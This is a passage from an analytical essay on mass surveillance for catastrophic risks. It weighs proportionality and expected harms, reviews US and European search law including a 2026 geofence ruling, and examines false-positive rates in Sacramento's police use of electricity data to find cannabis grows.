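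That comparison is only partly reassuring. These organisations are based in a country with independent courts and a free press, and Apple can't imprison anyone. A worldwide system would also have to be safe in countries without those protections. Bostrom's safeguards might make tyranny less likely, but neither he nor Nielsen shows that tyranny would then be less likely than the catastrophe the system is meant to prevent.

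Nobody knows how likely that catastrophe is, either. Nielsen points out that no ordinary experiment can test the hypothesis, because it covers every future technology, and the danger of each one depends on what else exists. Fire, for example, does less damage in a town with a fire brigade. He contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", that technology is extremely unlikely to make such a catastrophe almost inevitable. He thinks many people assume this without giving a reason.

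Experts' past confidence is a poor guide to whether a dangerous technology will work. Admiral William Leahy, an American officer who knew a lot about explosives, said the atomic bomb would never go off. Bostrom adds that someone might use a dangerous technology only hours or days after its discovery, while a surveillance system would take years to build.

This argument is a good reason to study the problem, but it only weakly supports building a panopticon. It would apply in any year, whatever the evidence, because some undiscovered technology could always be the exception. Like the judge's reasoning in the hydrogen bomb case, it also gives too little weight to probability.

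### Licences, treaties and proportionality

Governments can usually justify the monitoring they already do without appealing to the risk that civilisation could end. A laboratory that registers to hold a dangerous pathogen accepts inspections in return for permission to do work that is forbidden to others. Its staff know the rules before they start and can choose a different job. Explosives makers and nuclear plants are in a similar position.

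This justification weakens when people have no practical alternative, and it doesn't extend to everyone who uses a trade's products. Buying cold medicine, for example, doesn't make someone part of the pharmaceutical industry. In AI, the same reasoning would support inspecting the few companies that train the largest models, since they chose a risky business and can afford to comply. It would be a much less convincing reason to inspect a student with a few chips.

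Treaties rest on a different kind of consent. A state lets inspectors into its chemical plants because other states accept the same inspections, so each gives up some secrecy in return for some assurance about the others. But the government gives this consent, and the plant's owner and staff may have had no say. A dictator's signature is little evidence of what the country's scientists would accept. This matters more when a treaty intrudes on people's work and private lives, as the proposed AI treaty would by requiring researchers to attend interviews. A government can also withdraw its consent, as Iran did when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

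Proportionality can apply to people who have neither taken a licence nor joined a treaty. Monitoring is proportionate if it has a legitimate aim, it helps to achieve that aim, nothing less intrusive would work as well, and the benefit is worth the intrusion. In *Terrorizing Criminal Law*, Zedner (2014) calls the third condition the principle of the least restrictive alternative.

A pharmacy log that police can search has a legitimate aim, but it may not be the least restrictive way to achieve it, because purchase limits without police access might work about as well. DNA screening is easier to justify on this point, since no one has found a less intrusive way to catch a dangerous order before it ships.

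Proportionality is the most useful of these grounds for judging bulk monitoring, but it depends heavily on the judgment of whoever applies it. Some courts apply it more strictly than others, and an official who wants a programme will usually conclude that its benefits outweigh its harms.

### Liberty and security on a pair of scales

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2010), in *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*, thinks it is misleading to describe the last part of that test as balancing liberty against security, as people often do. That description suggests that everyone gives up some liberty and everyone becomes safer. In a passage that Zedner quotes, Waldron says the choice is more like weighing the interests of a dissident or a minority against those of the whole community. The majority may become safer while a few people bear most of the loss of liberty.

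Waldron also thinks a community must not do certain things to protect itself, even if people believe they are necessary. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the law still forbade the US government to round up Muslim or Arab residents and find out later which of them were suspects. A government that only weighed total benefits against total harms might have found a case for doing it.

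The scales metaphor has other faults. Sanchez (2011) objects that it treats privacy as a single quantity that security measures reduce. A thermal image of a house, a list of someone's medicines and a copy of a scientist's unpublished work expose different things, and some people would mind one much more than another. Macdonald (2009), in *The unbalanced imagery of anti-terrorism policy*, distinguishes the image of scales from the claim that liberty and security trade off against each other, and argues that both are flawed. Wittes (2016), in *Against A Crude Balance*, remarks that people still use the metaphor even as they try to reject it.

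One argument for giving security special weight is that people may need it before they can enjoy any other right, a possibility Waldron (2009) considers in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*. This is plausible when the threat is a weapon that could kill anyone. But when police raid a family's home by mistake, the family loses some security too, so the argument supports protection from the state as well as from attackers.

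### Comparing expected harms

Any decision about monitoring still involves a judgement about whether it prevents more harm than it causes. A simple calculation can show which assumptions matter most:

Harm prevented each year = P × H × R

The expected harm that monitoring prevents in a year is P × H × R, where P is the probability of the harm in that year without monitoring, H is the size of the harm, and R is the share of the risk that monitoring removes. For common harms, such as home drug laboratories, P is the expected number of cases. Dividing P × H × R by the number of people monitored gives the largest burden, in money, inconvenience and lost privacy, that the programme can place on each of them before it does more harm than good.

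Suppose that each home methamphetamine laboratory causes $500,000 of damage through fires, poisoning and clean-up, and that a pharmacy log reduces the number of laboratories by 36 per cent, the fall that researchers found in 35 states with pharmacy laws. For the number of laboratories there would be without a log, we can use the American seizure totals for 2004 (23,700) and 2023 (60). The calculation leaves out the harm from using the drug, because those laws did not change how much methamphetamine people took.

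Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack with an engineered disease that would kill a million Americans. At $10 million per life, close to the values American regulators use, the attack would do $10 trillion of harm. Suppose also that screening 100,000 DNA customers would remove 10 per cent of the risk, and that watching the whole population would remove half of it.

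| Programme | Expected harm a year without it | Share prevented | People monitored | Most it can cost each person a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy log, with 2004's laboratories | $11.9 billion | 36% | 300 million | $14 |
| Pharmacy log, with 2023's laboratories | $30 million | 36% | 335 million | 3 cents |
| DNA-order screening | $10 billion | 10% | 100,000 | $10,000 |
| Watching everyone | $10 billion | 50% | 335 million | $15 |

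The pharmacy log might have been justified in 2004 if people barely minded it. With only 60 laboratories left, it would be hard to justify even if it cost nothing to run. The log may be part of the reason so few remain, so abolishing it could bring some back, but that risk seems modest now that imports dominate the market.

DNA screening passes easily, because checking a customer costs far less than $10,000. It prevents only a fifth as much harm as watching everyone but affects about 3,000 times fewer people. Watching everyone fails on these numbers. It would have to cost less than $15 a person, and Bostrom's hypothetical price is $140, not counting the loss of privacy.

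But that result is easy to reverse. If the attack would kill 100 million people instead of one million, the $15 becomes $1,500, and the panopticon looks affordable. If the yearly chance of that larger attack is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the figure goes back to $15. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented attack that precisely, so supporters and opponents can each get the answer they want by choosing a reasonable-looking number.

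The share of the risk that monitoring removes matters just as much, but people tend to pay less attention to it. A system that attackers can easily avoid prevents almost nothing, however terrible the weapon. The calculation should also count only what a programme adds to cheaper measures. If licensing and DNA screening had already removed half of the risk, watching everyone would be worth half as much.

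The calculation should also include the risk of tyranny. A system that halves a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of an attack lowers that risk by 1 in 2,000. If it also adds more than a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of a tyranny as bad as the attack, it makes the country worse off even if it costs nothing. The risk of tyranny hardly arises with drug laboratories, because nobody would set up surveillance of the whole population to find one. With a weapon that could kill a large part of humanity, it may be the most important number in the calculation, and it is as uncertain as the chance of the attack.

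Waldron's objection would apply to the calculation even if the estimates were perfect. A programme that costs 300 million people $1 each has the same total cost as one that costs 10,000 members of an immigrant community $30,000 each, but most people would think the second is much less fair. A government that uses such a calculation should therefore also publish who bears the cost, and rule out some measures whatever the total.

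The source of the estimates also matters, because they usually come from the government that wants the programme, and much of its evidence is secret. Sagar (2009), in *Who Holds the Balance*, warns that the executive's control of state secrets can prevent others from reviewing its decisions even afterwards, and that partisanship can undermine a review when the information comes out. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the public heard confident claims about hidden weapons but could not see how few sources supported them.

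## When must the government get a warrant?

When police look for a hidden laboratory, American courts first decide whether what the officers did was a search under the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". They don't weigh harms and benefits in each case. Police usually need a warrant for a search, but the amendment doesn't limit activity that isn't a search, however many people it affects.

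In *Katz* (1967), a case about a microphone on a public telephone booth, the Supreme Court held that government action can count as a search even if officials don't enter or touch anyone's property. Under the test that grew out of the case, officials conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Courts have worked out much of what this test means in cases about hidden production.

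### Tracked chemicals, heat and aerial photographs

In *Knotts* (1983), Minnesota police suspected a man of buying chemicals to make drugs. With the seller's consent, they hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform, which the man then bought. Officers followed the drum by road into Wisconsin but lost it when the driver took evasive action. About an hour later, officers in a helicopter picked up the signal again at a secluded cabin. They watched the cabin for three days, got a warrant and found an amphetamine laboratory.

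The Supreme Court held unanimously that following the drum was not a search, because anyone could have watched the cars on public roads and the beeper only made that easier. Knotts objected that this reasoning would let police track any citizen all day. The Court replied that different principles might apply if the police ever did anything so sweeping.

*Karo* (1984) involved a similar beeper, in a can of ether that the buyers wanted for extracting cocaine from clothing. Over several months the can moved between houses and storage lockers before ending up in a rented house in Taos, New Mexico, where agents used the beeper to check that it was still inside. The Court held that this check was a search, because agents learned something about the inside of a home that they could not have seen from the street. Prosecutors could still use what the agents found, since the warrant application was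 strong enough without the beeper reading.

*Kyllo* (2001) involved a man growing cannabis at home in Oregon. One night, a federal agent in a parked car pointed a thermal imager at the house and saw that part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm. A judge issued a warrant based on the image, informants' tips and electricity bills, and agents found more than 100 plants.

The Court held, by five votes to four, that taking the image was a search. Officers need a warrant if they use a device that is "not in general public use" to learn something about a home that they could otherwise learn only by going in. The government argued that warm walls reveal nothing intimate, but the majority answered that every detail of a home is intimate. The rule's weak point is the phrase about public use, because thermal cameras that plug into a phone now cost a few hundred dollars. The Court has not said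 whether that changes the rule. It also did not decide whether the agents needed a warrant for the electricity bills.

Factories get less protection. In *Dow Chemical* (1986), the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to inspect a 2,000-acre chemical plant in Michigan a second time, but Dow refused. Rather than ask a judge for a warrant, the agency hired a commercial photographer to fly over the plant with a mapping camera. The pictures could show pipes half an inch wide when enlarged. Dow guarded the plant closely at ground level but had not covered the equipment between its buildings.

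The Court ruled for the agency, five to four. It thought the spaces between the buildings were more like an open field than a family's back yard, and anybody could lawfully have flown over them. It added that it might require a warrant for more advanced equipment that the public can't generally get, such as satellites. Companies now sell detailed satellite images to anyone who pays, so the government could probably photograph a suspected data centre from orbit without a warrant. A thermal image of a whole district would carry more legal risk, because it would also show the heat from people's homes.

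The Court has ruled on several other ways of looking for hidden drug production or dealing:

| Case | What officers did | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|
| *Oliver* (1984) | Walked past a "No Trespassing" sign and found a field of cannabis | No, because it was open land away from the house |
| *Ciraolo* (1986) | Flew over a fenced back yard and saw cannabis plants | No, because any passing aircraft had the same view |
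| *Dunn* (1987) | Crossed a ranch's fences and shone a torch into a barn that held a drug laboratory | No, because the barn was not part of the home and they stayed outside it |
| *Greenwood* (1988) | Went through rubbish bags left at the kerb | No, because the owner had left them where anyone could look |
| *Jardines* (2013) | Took a drug-detection dog onto a front porch | Yes, because the porch counts as part of the home |

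Homes therefore get the most protection, and open land and the outside of industrial sites get the least. This makes large plants much easier to look for than small laboratories. Satellites and aircraft can examine an enrichment plant or a big data centre without a judge's approval, but finding a few chips in a spare room would mean learning what goes on inside people's homes.

The *Greenwood* case probably also covers sewage testing at a treatment plant, although the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. It is less likely to cover sampling the drain of a single house, because people can't choose to keep their sewage the way they can choose to keep their rubbish.

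### Inspecting a business that nobody suspects

Inspectors often need to enter a building before they have any evidence against its owner. In *Camara* (1967), the Court held that a housing inspector needs a warrant to enter a home without the resident's consent. But the judge may issue the warrant without evidence about that particular home, as long as the inspections follow a reasonable plan, such as checking an area's older buildings. Federal drug law also uses this kind of warrant, called an administrative warrant. A DEA inspector who wants to check a chemical company's records without its consent normally gets one, and only has to show a valid public interest in the inspection.

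A few trades have even less protection. In *Burger* (1987), police visited a junkyard in Brooklyn under a New York law that let them inspect such businesses without a warrant. The owner had neither a licence nor the required record of his stock, and the officers found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the inspection because junkyards were "closely regulated". It set three conditions for inspecting such a business without a warrant:

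- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the trade.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
- The law does the job of a warrant by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting when, where and what officers may inspect.

*Patel* (2015) kept this exception narrow. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details and show them to any police officer who asked. A hotel keeper who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Court struck the rule down, five to four, because hotels had no chance to put their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing punishment. The city argued that hotels were closely regulated, but the majority replied that the Court had recognised only four such trades: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a junkyard. It added that many other businesses also need licences and must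 follow hygiene rules, and that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public.

No court has decided how to classify a data centre used for AI, so any answer is an inference from these cases. An ordinary data centre looks much more like a hotel than a gun dealer. It has to follow building and environmental rules, and most of what it does is harmless. Congress could license the few sites that train the most powerful models, with regular inspections as a condition. Whether a court allowed those inspections without a warrant would depend largely on whether it thought the training was dangerous in itself, and judges may well disagree about that.

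DNA suppliers would probably be easier to fit into the category, because an order for part of a dangerous virus is an obvious risk. But the new federal screening rules work through conditions on research grants, and a supplier can avoid them by not selling to grant-funded researchers. A bill from Senators Cotton and Klobuchar would regulate suppliers much more closely, though one new law may not be enough to satisfy a court.

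The classification matters less than it may seem, because under *Patel* officials can demand records with an administrative subpoena, which doesn't require probable cause, and only an owner who objects gets a hearing. If officials fear that the owner will destroy evidence, they can ask a judge for a warrant without telling the owner first. Such warrants would probably be more useful for data centres than for hotels, since a data centre's operator could stop a banned training run within minutes of hearing about an inspection.

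### Chemical weapons inspectors in the United States

A treaty can't remove a constitutional right, which was an obstacle to inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention therefore requires a country facing a challenge inspection to give "the greatest degree of access" that its own constitutional rules on searches allow.

Congress worked out the details in a 1998 law. Officials first ask the owner for consent, who may refuse for any reason. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials can get an administrative warrant by showing that the treaty covers the plant and that it was selected fairly. For a challenge inspection, they need an ordinary criminal warrant with probable cause. Inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after reaching the country before they enter the site, so a judge has about four and a half days to decide.

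The arrangement works well on paper for declared plants but is weaker for hidden ones. The accusing government may not want to show its intelligence to an American judge. If the judge then refused the warrant, the United States would have to offer some other evidence that the site was innocent. The 1998 law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty gives members no such right. Nobody has tested any of this, because no country has requested a challenge inspection.

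An AI treaty could use the same two-part system. Administrative warrants would suit regular checks of declared data centres, and these checks could follow a published plan. A search for a secret data centre would need probable cause. The draft treaty's interviews with researchers would raise separate questions, since people can refuse to give answers that might incriminate them.

### Records in other people's hands

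The police often don't have to enter a building, because a bank, shop or utility already holds the information they want. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose constitutional privacy protection for information they give to a business.

The doctrine comes partly from a case about hidden production. In January 1973, a warehouse in Georgia caught fire, and firefighters found a 7,500-gallon whiskey distillery inside. Federal agents then used subpoenas to get the bank records of Mitch Miller, who had rented the building. In *Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that he couldn't object, because he had chosen to give the information to the bank and had taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. Three years later, in *Smith*, the Court applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials.

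The government can also require businesses to report on their customers. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld federal rules that made banks keep customers' records and report large cash transactions. Laws that make chemical sellers or cloud companies report suspicious customers would probably be lawful for similar reasons.

*Carpenter* (2018) was the first big exception. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained a suspect's phone location records from wireless companies without a warrant. By five votes to four, the Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. The records revealed far more about the suspect's life than bank records or dialled numbers, and he had not really chosen to share them, because people can hardly live without a phone. The Court called its decision narrow and did not say whether police needed a warrant for less than seven days of records.

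### The *Chatrie* decision

The Court answered that question on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In May 2019, a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia. Security footage appeared to show him talking on a phone. The police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were in a particular area at a particular time. Google's Location History service recorded users' positions about every two minutes, and more than 500 million people had switched it on.

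The police drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union. Google first gave them an hour of anonymous location data on 19 users who had been inside the circle. It then gave them two hours of data on nine of those users, including places outside the circle, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

The Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining his location data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, found the case for protection at least as strong as in *Carpenter*. Google's data were accurate to about 20 metres and could show which floor of a building someone was on. They also let police choose any place and look back at everyone who had been there.

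The government argued that two hours of movements reveal very little. Kagan replied that a single trip can show that someone visited a psychiatrist or attended a political rally. More importantly, a search of a small amount of private information is still a search, as in *Kyllo*, where the thermal image showed nothing intimate.

The government also argued that Chatrie had volunteered the data, since only about a third of Google's account holders had turned the service on. The majority was not convinced. Google had repeatedly urged users to turn it on and warned some that their phones would not "work correctly" otherwise, without explaining how much it would record. Nearly everything people do on a phone involves agreeing to some service, and Kagan thought they shouldn't lose their privacy by using a phone in the ordinary way.

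The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. That court must consider whether the police had probable cause at each stage and described what they wanted specifically enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled the second and third stages unlawful, because officers chose whom to investigate further without going back to a judge. The officers had first asked for more data on all 19 people, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Three of the nine people they chose had visited homes, a school or a hospital.

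Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that a search had occurred but would drop the expectation-of-privacy test. He argued that the location history was Chatrie's own property, like a diary he had left with someone else. Google's terms called it "your" information, and users could edit or delete it. Law & Liberty's *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy* (2026) suggests that his opinion may matter more than the majority's in the long run.

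Justice Samuel Alito, in the main dissent, thought the third-party doctrine should have settled the case. Chatrie had chosen to use the service, Google used the data for its own business, and the police had asked for only two hours of data centred on a public place. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but agreed with Alito that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy. Alito also objected that the ruling would almost certainly not help Chatrie, because courts usually admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant. Google had also moved the data onto users' phones in July 2025, so it could no longer answer such warrants.

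The ruling still matters. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that many other apps, including one from Starbucks, still collect location data, and that police will now normally need a warrant to get it. It agrees that Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing.

Alito's best point is that the new rule's limits are unclear. Card payments can show which doctors, churches and political groups a person pays, yet *Miller* still lets police get bank records without a warrant. He asked whether police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Google searches, and the majority didn't say.

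### Purchases, electricity and cloud computing after *Chatrie*

The ruling covers only phone location data, so its effect on other records can only be inferred. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* suggest considering how much the records reveal and whether people really have a choice about sharing them.

The police can probably still search pharmacy logs of cold medicine without a warrant. Each entry reveals little, and customers know the shop is recording the sale because they have to show identification. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that patients had no reasonable expectation of privacy in a state database of opioid prescriptions, which are arguably more sensitive. But Gorsuch doubts that most Americans think they have no privacy in their pharmacists' records. A database that combined all of a person's purchases would be easier to challenge than a log of one medicine.

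The case for protecting electricity data is stronger, because nobody can easily live without electricity and frequent meter readings reveal a household's routine. In a 2018 case about Naperville, Illinois, a federal appeals court held that a city utility searched homes by reading their meters every 15 minutes. It allowed the readings because the city used them to run the grid rather than to investigate crime, but warned that it might rule differently if the police had easy access. Monthly totals reveal much less. In 2012 another appeals court let the DEA subpoena the power records of three Alaskan homes, and *Chatrie* doesn't clearly overrule that decision. State law may be stricter, as it was when a California court stopped Sacramento's utility from handing over customers' data in bulk.

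Police would almost certainly need a warrant to read the code and trained models that a researcher stores with a cloud company, because these closely resemble the emails and documents that Kagan described as the user's own. A bill showing that a customer rented 10,000 chips for a month looks more like a bank record. A detailed log of what those chips were doing is harder to classify, because the company creates it for its own purposes but it might reveal the customer's research. It may also matter whether the customer is a person or a corporation, because the Supreme Court has long held that corporations have weaker privacy rights.

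These rules are somewhat helpful to anyone looking for a large secret training run, because the records that would reveal it, such as chip orders, rental bills and the power use of commercial sites, are mostly the least protected. Records that would reveal a small research project tend to have more protection.

*Chatrie* leaves open whether a judge can authorise a search of many people's records to find one unknown offender, which is the most important question for bulk monitoring. Even if a judge can authorise this for geofences, the same may not hold for hidden laboratories. The police in Virginia knew that someone had robbed the credit union and roughly when, but an agency that wants to search a region's household power records usually doesn't know that anyone there has committed a crime. A warrant requires a "fair probability" that the search will find evidence, and the chance that a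 randomly chosen home contains a laboratory is tiny.

Gorsuch noted in his opinion that the government conducts a search even when it makes a private party look through someone's property on its behalf. A law requiring suppliers to screen every DNA order might therefore make each screening a government search. The suppliers' best answer is that they have to read a sequence anyway to make the DNA, and that customers know this when they order. A requirement to scan every query sent to an AI system would be harder to defend this way.

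### Foreign surveillance under Section 702

The Fourth Amendment gives little protection to foreigners outside the United States. In *Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not cover a Mexican suspect's homes in Mexico, which American drug agents had searched without a warrant.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, relies on that difference. It lets intelligence agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the agencies' procedures once a year, but not each target. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies have used the power to investigate weapons proliferation, and in 2024 Congress extended it to the international production of drugs such as fentanyl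 and their precursors.

In late 2026, Section 702 is no longer law, but collection under it continues. The House of Representatives voted down an extension on 11 June, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), and the repeal took effect the next day. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they expire. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court last approved the programme in March 2026, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027, as Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

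If Congress does nothing by then, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That category already includes foreigners involved in spreading weapons of mass destruction, so investigations of nuclear or nerve agent suppliers could continue, though more slowly. Chip smugglers might be harder to cover unless the agencies could show that they worked for a foreign government. The agencies don't depend on Section 702 for collection outside the United States, and two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to consider an executive order to fill any gap.

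The main dispute is about Americans' communications. When a foreign target emails someone in Ohio, the agencies collect both sides of the conversation, and the FBI can later search the database for the American's name without a warrant. The FBI made 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The latest rise was about 34 per cent, which the intelligence agencies' annual report calls slight. In a ruling released in January 2025, a federal judge in New York held that searches for Americans' data generally need a warrant.

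The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That is a strong argument for collecting foreigners' messages, but it has little bearing on whether the FBI should be able to search those messages for information about Americans without asking a judge. Congress could require a warrant for these searches and keep the rest of the programme. One bill before it would do this, and another would renew the law unchanged.

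Supporters of renewing Section 702 hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress took office. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) expected the incoming Democratic majority to reform the programme instead. More than 25 civil society groups wrote to oppose the plan on 12 November. Senator Ron Wyden, who has long wanted a warrant rule, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. As of 18 November, the negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

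### The European test

European courts ask a broader question under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A government may interfere with these rights only if it has a legal basis, pursues an aim such as national security or preventing crime, and does no more than is "necessary in a democratic society". The last condition is close to the test of proportionality.

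Article 8 can also protect businesses. In *Colas Est* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against France after officials raided construction companies and took thousands of documents without a judge's approval. The court accepted that a state might have more freedom to intrude on a company than on a home, but found that French law gave the officials too much power with too few checks.

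The leading case on bulk monitoring is *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), which journalists and campaign groups brought after Edward Snowden revealed how British and American agencies collected internet traffic. The British agency GCHQ intercepted messages in bulk from undersea cables, filtered them by search terms and passed some to analysts. The court held that a state may do this without suspecting each person whose messages it collects, but that safeguards must cover the whole process and become stronger as officials move from collecting messages to reading a particular person's.

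Britain's system failed in three ways. A government minister approved the interception, when an independent body should have. Warrant applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use. And analysts could search for a named person without first getting specific approval inside the agency.

The ruling concerned intercepted messages, so it doesn't directly cover power or purchase records. If European judges applied the same reasoning to those records, a government could scan a region's electricity data for hidden sites, provided an independent body approved the scan, the criteria were clear beforehand and someone could review the results. In the United States, the same scan might need no warrant if a court applied the third-party doctrine, or be impossible if the court treated it as a search and required probable cause for every home.

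The European approach fits bulk monitoring better because it can limit a programme without banning it, but it also gives governments more discretion. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque objected that the court should have insisted on reasonable suspicion, and warned that the judgment opened the way to an electronic "Big Brother" in Europe. Procedural safeguards can make a search more careful, but they don't reduce the number of innocent people whose records it covers.

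## How often are innocent people flagged, and what happens to them?

Any search of many people's records will flag some who have done nothing wrong. The number depends on the test's accuracy and on the base rate, the share of the monitored population engaged in the targeted activity. If the base rate is very low, most flags will be false positives, meaning innocent people or sites flagged by mistake.

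Take a city of 1,000,000 homes, 100 of which contain a drug laboratory. A test flags 90 per cent of the laboratories and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other homes. It therefore flags 90 laboratories and 9,999 innocent homes, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. In general:

share of flags that are right = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of real cases that the test catches, and f is the share of innocent homes that it flags. In this city, a flagged household has a 0.9 per cent chance of being guilty, though someone who hears that the test clears 99 per cent of innocent homes may assume that guilt is almost certain.

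A second test helps a great deal if it is independent, meaning that its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. A second test of the same quality, used only on the flagged homes, would flag 81 of the laboratories and about 100 of the innocent homes. Nearly half of the homes still flagged would then contain laboratories. However, the two tests together would miss 19 laboratories instead of 10.

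In practice, tests often make the same mistakes. A large house with electric heating has a high power bill, and it may also look warm to a thermal camera. Suppose that the second test wrongly flags half of the innocent homes that the first one flagged, instead of 1 per cent of them. It then adds very little:

| Tests | Laboratories flagged | Innocent homes flagged | Share of flags that are right |
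|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two, independent | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Two, with shared mistakes | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| Three, independent | 73 | 1 | 99% |

Human reports can fail in the same way, since two informants who have heard the same rumour are really one source.

Flags are also much more likely to be correct when the activity is more common. In 2017, the head of Sacramento's cannabis office estimated that 1,000 homes in the city contained illegal cannabis grows. The city has roughly 190,000 homes, so that would be about 1 in 190. At that rate, about a third of the homes flagged by the test above would contain an illegal grow. But according to EFF's *First Amended Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Complaint*, the estimate came from lists of heavy electricity users, so it can't be used to check how accurate those lists were.

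### Ten years of electricity lists

The lists came from the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), the publicly owned company that supplies nearly everyone in the area. Around 2014, a city police captain arranged for officers to regularly ask SMUD for the names and addresses of homes that used a lot of power. Officers didn't have to suspect anyone at those addresses. EFF counts more than 33,000 tips to police over the next decade, from searches of a database of 650,000 customers.

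EFF's *Stipulation Regarding Voluminous Evidence* (2025) includes a log of the early requests, which the city accepted as evidence but SMUD did not. On the first form, from November 2014, an officer requested every home in two zip codes using "7 Kwh or more". The officer presumably meant 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month, since any occupied home would meet a threshold of 7. County sheriff's deputies and police from nearby towns soon sent forms too. In June 2016, a SMUD analyst sent city police 222 addresses marked as "growing", 155 of them in a single zip code. A list from April 2018 contained 403 addresses in another zip code.

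Most requests in 2015 asked for homes that used more than 5,000 kilowatt-hours a month. Some in 2017 lowered the threshold to 4,000, and one officer was happy to go lower if the result would "still almost guarantee a grow". By 2023 the threshold was 2,800, and EFF reports that one SMUD analyst admitted using more than that at home in a single month. Each cut put more ordinary households on the lists. The city says it lowered the threshold because growers had bought more efficient equipment, which may well be true.

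Police later combined the threshold with a second test. According to the City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025), they asked SMUD about every three months which homes used more than 2,800 kilowatt-hours. SMUD then looked for a daily pattern typical of the lamps that growers use. In October 2023, about 4,800 customers in the city exceeded the threshold, but only four also had the pattern. The three lists from 2024 contained nine, six and nine homes.

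High power use alone appears to have been very weak evidence of growing, because the second test ruled out more than 99.9 per cent of the homes. The city points out that only a civilian employee saw the long list and that officers received the short one. That is a real protection, but it came late, since officers had directly received lists of hundreds of addresses in earlier years.

What happened to a flagged household depended mainly on how much electricity it used. If it used less than 8,000 kilowatt-hours, police usually sent a letter warning that someone might be growing cannabis there illegally. They gave the household 30 days to fix any violation and asked it to call a sergeant afterwards. If nobody called, police typically asked SMUD for newer data. If the household used more than 8,000 kilowatt-hours, or police already knew the people there, officers investigated without sending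 a letter and applied for a search warrant if they found enough evidence.

### How accurate were the tips?

Nobody knows what share of the 33,000 tips were right. The closest figure in the court papers concerns search warrants. City police obtained 575 warrants that began with SMUD data between 2018 and 2023, and the city's expert found that 97 per cent led to the seizure of an illegal crop. (Elsewhere in the same brief, the city gives nearly 97 per cent as the share of its cannabis investigations that began with SMUD data, which is a different claim.)

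If the figure for warrants is right, only about 17 searches in six years found nothing, so city police rarely raided the wrong house. But this number reflects the whole investigation, because officers had driven past the house, checked other records and dropped the leads that looked weak before going to a judge.

The tips' accuracy also can't be found by dividing the roughly 558 successful searches by the 33,000 tips, which gives less than 2 per cent. The tips cover a longer period than the searches and went to several police forces, and the same home could be listed repeatedly. Some growers may also have stopped when the letter arrived. The share of tips that were correct could be well above 2 per cent, and it probably changed as the threshold fell.

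Better records might have settled the question. According to EFF's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), SMUD kept few of its communications with police, so the lawyers had to reconstruct the programme from the city's files and by subpoenaing other local governments. Some of the people involved had doubts at the time. An analyst told police that one list included customers who had "never had a grow pattern". An officer trying to get a colleague his first cannabis warrant complained to SMUD that "everything we send out is garbage".

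The known mistakes have ordinary explanations. One elderly woman left her lights on because she felt safer that way, according to her daughter. Other customers were mining cryptocurrency, which is legal and uses a lot of power.

### Evidence of ethnic profiling

Sacramento fined property owners $500 for every cannabis plant above the six that state law allows, so the owner of a house with 206 plants could owe $100,000. EFF alleged in its complaint that the city issued nearly $100 million in fines in two years, and that it fined landlords even when police had no evidence that the landlords knew what their tenants were doing. It also alleged that 86 per cent of the penalties went to owners with recognisably Asian names. About a fifth of the city's residents are Asian.

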